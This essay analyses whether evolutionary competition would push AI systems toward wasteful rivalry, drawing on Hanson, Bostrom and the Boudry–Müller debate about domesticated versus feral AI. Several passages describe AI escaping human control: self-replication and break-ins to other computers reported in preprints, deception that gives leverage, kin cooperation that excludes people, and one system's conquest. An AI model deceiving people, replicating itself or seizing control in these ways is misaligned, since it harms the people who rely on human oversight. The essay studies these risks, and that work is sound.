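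Suppose a colony's resources double every century, starting with enough to launch one seed, and only 1 seed in 1,000 survives the journey. Colonists who stay 1,200 years launch 4,096 seeds and found about four new colonies. Those who leave after 1,000 years launch 1,024 seeds and found about one, but they gain 200 years at every stop and take the best places before the slower colonists arrive. Colonists who leave even sooner die out. At the frontier, selection therefore favours settlers who spread as fast as they can while still replacing themselves, and a colony's thousandfold growth only makes up for the seeds that die on the way.

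Selection in this model also rewards tougher seeds. Hanson calculates that a trillion ordinary seeds are worth as much as a million that are twice as penetrating, or a thousand that are four times as penetrating. The competition uses up the growth of settlers at the frontier, but large regions behind them could remain quiet and full of unused resources.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The future of human evolution* (2004) describes a different loss, in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organisation but eliminates every kind of being that people care about. In one scenario, minds hand over more and more of their functions to specialised modules until nobody is left to enjoy the results. In another, the fittest workers do only repetitive labour. These workers need not fight anyone or reproduce less than they could, so this loss can happen without the waste that trees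 suffer.

Bostrom's remedy is a "singleton", a world order with only one independent decision-maker at its highest level, which could change what selection rewards. The need for it depends on the assumption that free competition would lead to these futures by default. Bostrom writes that "we have no strong reason either for or against this assumption".

### The case that AI is domesticated

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). They accept that AI meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents take more control of it. Wolves became dogs because people chose the tamer ones, and companies, customers and regulators likewise want AI that is obedient and helpful. Competition between companies need not favour selfish systems if customers want docile ones.

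In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry extends the argument to Müller's team. Their examples of AI moving towards an ecosystem include the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result on programming tasks. Boudry replies that people choose the tasks, so people still decide which agents leave descendants. He also points out that chess computers have become far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control.

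Müller, Steels and Szathmáry objected that domestication assumes central control. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. One person may then select for a system that evades filters, and another for one that attacks computers. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, by many breeders with different aims. Medieval farmers also produced their crop varieties without coordination. A harmful system bred by a criminal serves the criminal's purposes, as an addictive cigarette serves the tobacco company's.

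Human control over which AI systems are kept does not by itself prevent selection for rivalry. A plant breeder who picks the largest plants from a mixed plot selects for rivalry, and so does a bank that keeps whichever trading program earns the most at other programs' expense, whether or not they mean to. If the bank instead compares programs by what they add to the combined earnings of all its programs, it selects against rivalry, as breeders do when they grow each variety in its own plot.

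### The exchange in July 2026

Boudry summarized his case in a letter to the journal that had published *Evolvable AI*. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thought the researchers had overstated how close it was. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that people should act before they are certain when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society.

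They also argued that breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. For example, if a system fails dangerously in 1 in 10,000 situations, a developer who tests it in 1,000 situations has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no such failure. A system that deceives people, whether it learned to in training or evolved to do so, gains leverage over them that it might use to replicate.

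Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replied that dog breeders knew nothing about genes and still produced tame dogs. He objected that precaution can also do harm, as when governments suspended a Covid vaccine that prevented more blood clots than it caused. He argued that apparent deception by a language model comes from imitating human writing. A moth with false eyes on its wings leaves more offspring if the disguise works, but the model's future copies do not depend on whether it fools anyone.

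That last argument is weaker where users choose between systems. Hendrycks points out that people may adopt a system because it seems useful, even if it isn't, and that training can reward a system for telling people what they already believe. Successful deception then affects which systems spread. Boudry's better defence is that laboratories retrain models when they notice such behaviour. Retraining corresponds to the copying term in the Price equation, but it can't correct behaviour that the laboratories miss.

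### What both sides concede

Both sides agree that AI that reproduces without supervision could be dangerous. *The Selfish Machine* accepts that superintelligent systems competing in this way "could pose a grave danger to human societies". Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but thinks somebody will probably release one eventually, by accident or on purpose, and that it would then be very hard to eradicate. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* notes that Müller and his co-authors accept that evolvable AI is less likely to be catastrophic while people keep breeder-like control.

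They also agree that the danger does not begin at human-level intelligence, a threshold that Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a version of Boudry's essay, calls somewhat arbitrary. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, reports that domesticated organisms do return to the wild, even though domestication can leave them poorly suited to life there.

They still disagree about how near such a release is and how bad it would be. Boudry expects something like the contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has continued for decades without a catastrophe. New viruses spread for a while until defenders catch up. He thinks people would use well-behaved AI to hunt down feral AI.

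### Self-replication in tests

The reply to Boudry cites two preprints as evidence that the threat is close. One, from 2025, reports that AI systems replicated themselves without human intervention. According to Müller and colleagues, they did so without an explicit instruction. The other, from 2026, reports that language models broke into other computers and copied themselves there without human help.

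Müller and colleagues acknowledge that these abilities did not result from evolution. For selection to act, the copies would also have to vary in ways that their own copies inherit, and some variants would have to spread faster than others over many generations. The copies would need computers to run on, and people would be trying to remove them. A test in which a system copies itself therefore weakens the claim that AI cannot leave its breeders' control, but provides little evidence about whether a population could persist outside that control or how much effort its members would put into rivalry.

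### Testing the analogy

The conditions that decided how far trees, stags and insects escalate can be applied to AI one at a time.

| Condition | Favours total commitment if | For AI systems, this depends on | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | A small lead wins nearly everything | How sharply users, or control of computers, shift to a slightly better system | Unmeasured; users with different needs lower it |
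| Shared resources | Rivals can take most of what anyone produces | How well a system can protect its processor time, money and data | Memory was shared in Tierra; companies can protect their own hardware, though imperfectly |
| Returns to investment | Further effort keeps bringing large gains | Whether more computing keeps improving attack, persuasion or concealment | Computer viruses have gained only temporary leads; self-improvement might behave differently |
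| Value of the future | Those who hold back have little left to gain | What a system loses by staying out, or by deletion | Backups make deletion cheap; no evidence on what feral systems could gain by staying out |
| Relatedness | Rivals are strangers | Whether rivals are copies of one system | Exact copies are possible; different developers' systems are not copies |
| Policing | Nobody shares out gains or removes cheaters | Who controls copying, and how completely | People control most copying now; regulators lack a measurable threshold for acting |

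Decisiveness might be the easiest of these to measure. If a system with twice as much invested in it attracts four times as many users, r is 2, and the budget formula gives a share of 64 per cent for ten competitors. Researchers could estimate r from how users move between systems. They would also have to separate wasteful investment from useful investment. Trunks don't benefit a forest as a whole, but a company that attracts users by making its system more accurate also benefits those users.

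How much of a resource is shared can matter more than decisiveness. Suppose n programs each have one unit of processor time a day, to divide between earning and taking. A share c of everything they earn is open to theft, and the programs divide that pool in proportion to the effort each puts into taking. Each keeps the rest of its own earnings. If all of them put a share x of their time into taking, a program gains nothing by changing its own share when:

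c·(1 − x)(n − 1)/(n·x) = 1 − c + c/n

The left side is what a little more taking brings in. The right side is what the program gives up by earning less, which is its protected income and its own 1/n of the pool. Solving for x gives:

x = c(n − 1)/n

This share is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), since any other share does worse against it. With ten programs, each puts 9 per cent of its time into taking from the others if a tenth of their earnings is exposed, 45 per cent if half is exposed, and 90 per cent if everything is. With a thousand programs and nothing protected, each puts in 99.9 per cent, although r is only 1. The budget formula never gives more than half at that value of r, because a male who spends less on weapons keeps all the benefit of his own survival, whereas a program that earns more here loses nearly all of the gain to its rivals.

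Passwords, encryption and property law therefore keep a program's resources from its rivals, much as private light is out of reach of a plant's neighbours. People can also make more computing power, unlike sunlight. If a system's owner builds another data centre and keeps control of it, the system gets more processor time without taking any from others.

Returns to investment are harder to judge, because they may come in jumps. A flaw in widely used software can give an attacker access to a very large number of computers at once, then nothing more once owners have fixed it. Similarly, a single substitution made some garter snakes resistant to any local newt. Returns could also speed up over time if a system used its gains to improve itself. Boudry thinks evolution could end in human extinction only if such improvement ran so fast that nobody could respond, which he considers very implausible.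 The reply to him mentions self-accelerating feedback as a reason for caution about any predicted timescale.

A fight to the death is worthwhile for an animal when the prize is worth more than its future, but a program that can be restored from a backup may lose little by dying. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, which considers software copies of human minds, describes storing a worker at its most productive moment and running a fresh copy for each short task. Much of the benefit comes from deleting copies that do not object. If restoring a program takes 1 hour of processor time and the prize is worth 10 hours, an even fight brings an average gain of 4.5 hours. Programs with backups might therefore fight to the end often, but each fight would use up only a tenth of the prize.

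Exclusion could also lower the value of the future. Grafen's desperado effect arises when a rule leaves some animals with no prospects unless they fight. Feral programs that can never obtain computing power lawfully are in a similar position. Selection would favour those that attack, because peaceful ones would leave no copies. A ban on releasing such programs reduces their number, but it cannot make restraint advantageous for those that remain.

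Partial policing, like the monthly searches, favours whatever escapes it. Müller and colleagues therefore recommend that human control over AI reproduction be central and complete. Regulators would first have to know which systems need such control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems gives regulators nothing to measure. They propose assessing whether the system around a model can evolve, rather than examining the model alone.

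### Foresight

Understanding a wasteful race does not change its payoffs, though an AI system, unlike a tree, might recognise the race and stay out of it. In the made-up forest, all the trees would be better off short, but a tree that knew this would still make 12 seeds instead of 10 by growing tall among short trees, and 6 instead of 4 among tall ones. Hanson's colonists plan ahead and correctly anticipate one another, but they still use up their growth in the race. Hendrycks gives the example of the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union kept nuclear weapons on alert although neither wanted the war that this made more likely.

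Foresight helps more when the same parties meet repeatedly. Suppose two programs face the forest's payoffs in every round, each can change its behaviour between rounds, and there is a chance w that another round follows. Each holds back until the other does not, and then competes for good. Holding back brings 10 per round. Competing brings 12 once and 6 per round afterwards, so restraint is worthwhile when:

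10 ≥ 12(1 − w) + 6w, so w ≥ 1/3

Restraint would therefore last between two programs that expect to meet again at least a third of the time. It is more fragile in a large population, where a cheater can move on to strangers, unless they know its reputation. Hendrycks expects this kind of reciprocity to develop among AIs, but expects it to exclude people once they have little to offer in return.

### Bargains

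Unlike two stags, two AI systems might be able to agree to divide a prize and save the resources they would have used fighting over it. Hanson (2008) argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the behaviour of our descendants in space will depend on how strongly they coordinate. Genes coordinate within a body and animals within a tribe, while larger groups compete with little restraint. If AI systems could coordinate on a larger scale, models from biology would overestimate how much they waste.

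A bargain can end the fighting without ending the investment in arms. If ten systems agree to split every prize in proportion to each one's chance of winning it by force, a stronger system still gets a larger share. Each system therefore gains as much from arming as before, and the balance point in the budget formula does not change. Animals that judge each other's antlers before fighting have the same problem. To reduce investment in arms, an agreement has to fix the shares regardless of strength, or limit the arms and check that everyone complies.

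It may be difficult to check whether an AI system will keep an agreement. A program can show another its code, but a neural network's behaviour is hard to work out from its weights, and Hendrycks warns that such networks may remain too complex for people to understand. The agreement must also bind newcomers. At Hanson's frontier, nobody can stop a settler that ignores the rules, because it is already travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

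### Identical copies

AI systems can be as closely related as clones. In the relatedness formula, contestants with a relatedness of 1 invest nothing in rivalry, so a thousand copies of one program should cooperate fully.

Relatedness protects a group only while its members share the genes, or code, that make them cooperate. A cancer cell is nearly identical to its neighbours and still competes with them. If one copy of a program changes and starts taking processor time from the others, its descendants can spread in the same way. Unlike a cell, a program can check its code exactly against a stored original before every copy. That would stop harmful variation but also stop the population from adapting, so a feral lineage that checked itself perfectly might lose to one that did not.

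Cooperation within a lineage also doesn't benefit those outside it. Hendrycks argues that kinship would make AIs favour one another over people, and that competition between groups makes members kinder to their own group and more vicious to others. He states the condition for kin selection backwards, since helping a relative spreads when relatedness is greater than the ratio of cost to benefit. His conclusion still holds, because people and AI systems share no ancestry that could make relatedness positive. The ten colonies in the earlier example likewise put most of what they saved through internal peace into competing with one another.

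### Redesign

Natural selection depends on useful mutations arising, whereas an AI system might write its own improvements, pass on what it has learned, or find and add code that another system has developed. Open Forum compares this borrowing to bacteria picking up resistance genes from other species. In Digital Red Queen, a language model already proposed the changes that selection acted on.

Redesign can work against rivalry, because developers can remove a competitive trait from every copy at once, whereas trees in a forest have no way to all become shorter together. But a system that redesigns itself for its own advantage faces the same payoffs as a mutant, because the definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy covers every alternative, however it arises. Redesign can change how quickly a population reaches such a strategy and whether it can get past points where small changes bring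 no benefit. For example, a newt with slightly more poison gains nothing against a fully resistant snake, so the arms race stalls. A designer could restart it by going straight to a poison that works.

Boudry claims that selfishness would need long periods of blind selection, which he puts at thousands of generations in one essay and millions of rounds in the other. How long that would take depends on how fast the programs reproduce. If a feral program made a generation every hour, 5,000 generations would take about seven months and a million would take 114 years. A variant with a 1 per cent advantage, which takes about 920 generations to spread through a population, would do so in 38 days. Unsupervised copies could keep up this pace only if they quickly found computers to run on, since copies with no free processor have to wait for others to stop.

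### Conquest

Arms races in biology seldom end with one side winning completely. Boudry argues that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely kill all their prey. In a footnote, he admits an exception, which is that human hunters drove several species of large animal extinct in the late Pleistocene because they were far more capable than their prey. He thinks feral AIs would have a harder time because they would face domesticated AIs instead of large, unintelligent animals.

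A final victory would end the waste, since a winner with no rivals needs no weapons. If rivalry took 90 per cent of all resources for 10 years and none for the next 990, it would take 0.9 per cent of the total over the thousand years. However, the winner, which Bostrom calls a singleton, would decide what happens to the other 99.1 per cent, and it would be an improvement only if it valued what people value. It would also have to keep its own copies from competing with one another.

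The prospect of conquest makes the period before it more dangerous. A stag that walks away from a fight may breed next year, so he has something to lose by risking his life. If one system's victory would leave every other system with nothing, a system that stays out has no future to protect. The condition for fighting to the death then holds for any system with a chance of winning, and each does best to commit everything it has. This applies only if the systems expect the victory to be permanent. If defenders usually catch up, as they have with computer viruses, a system that holds back this year can still gain something next year.
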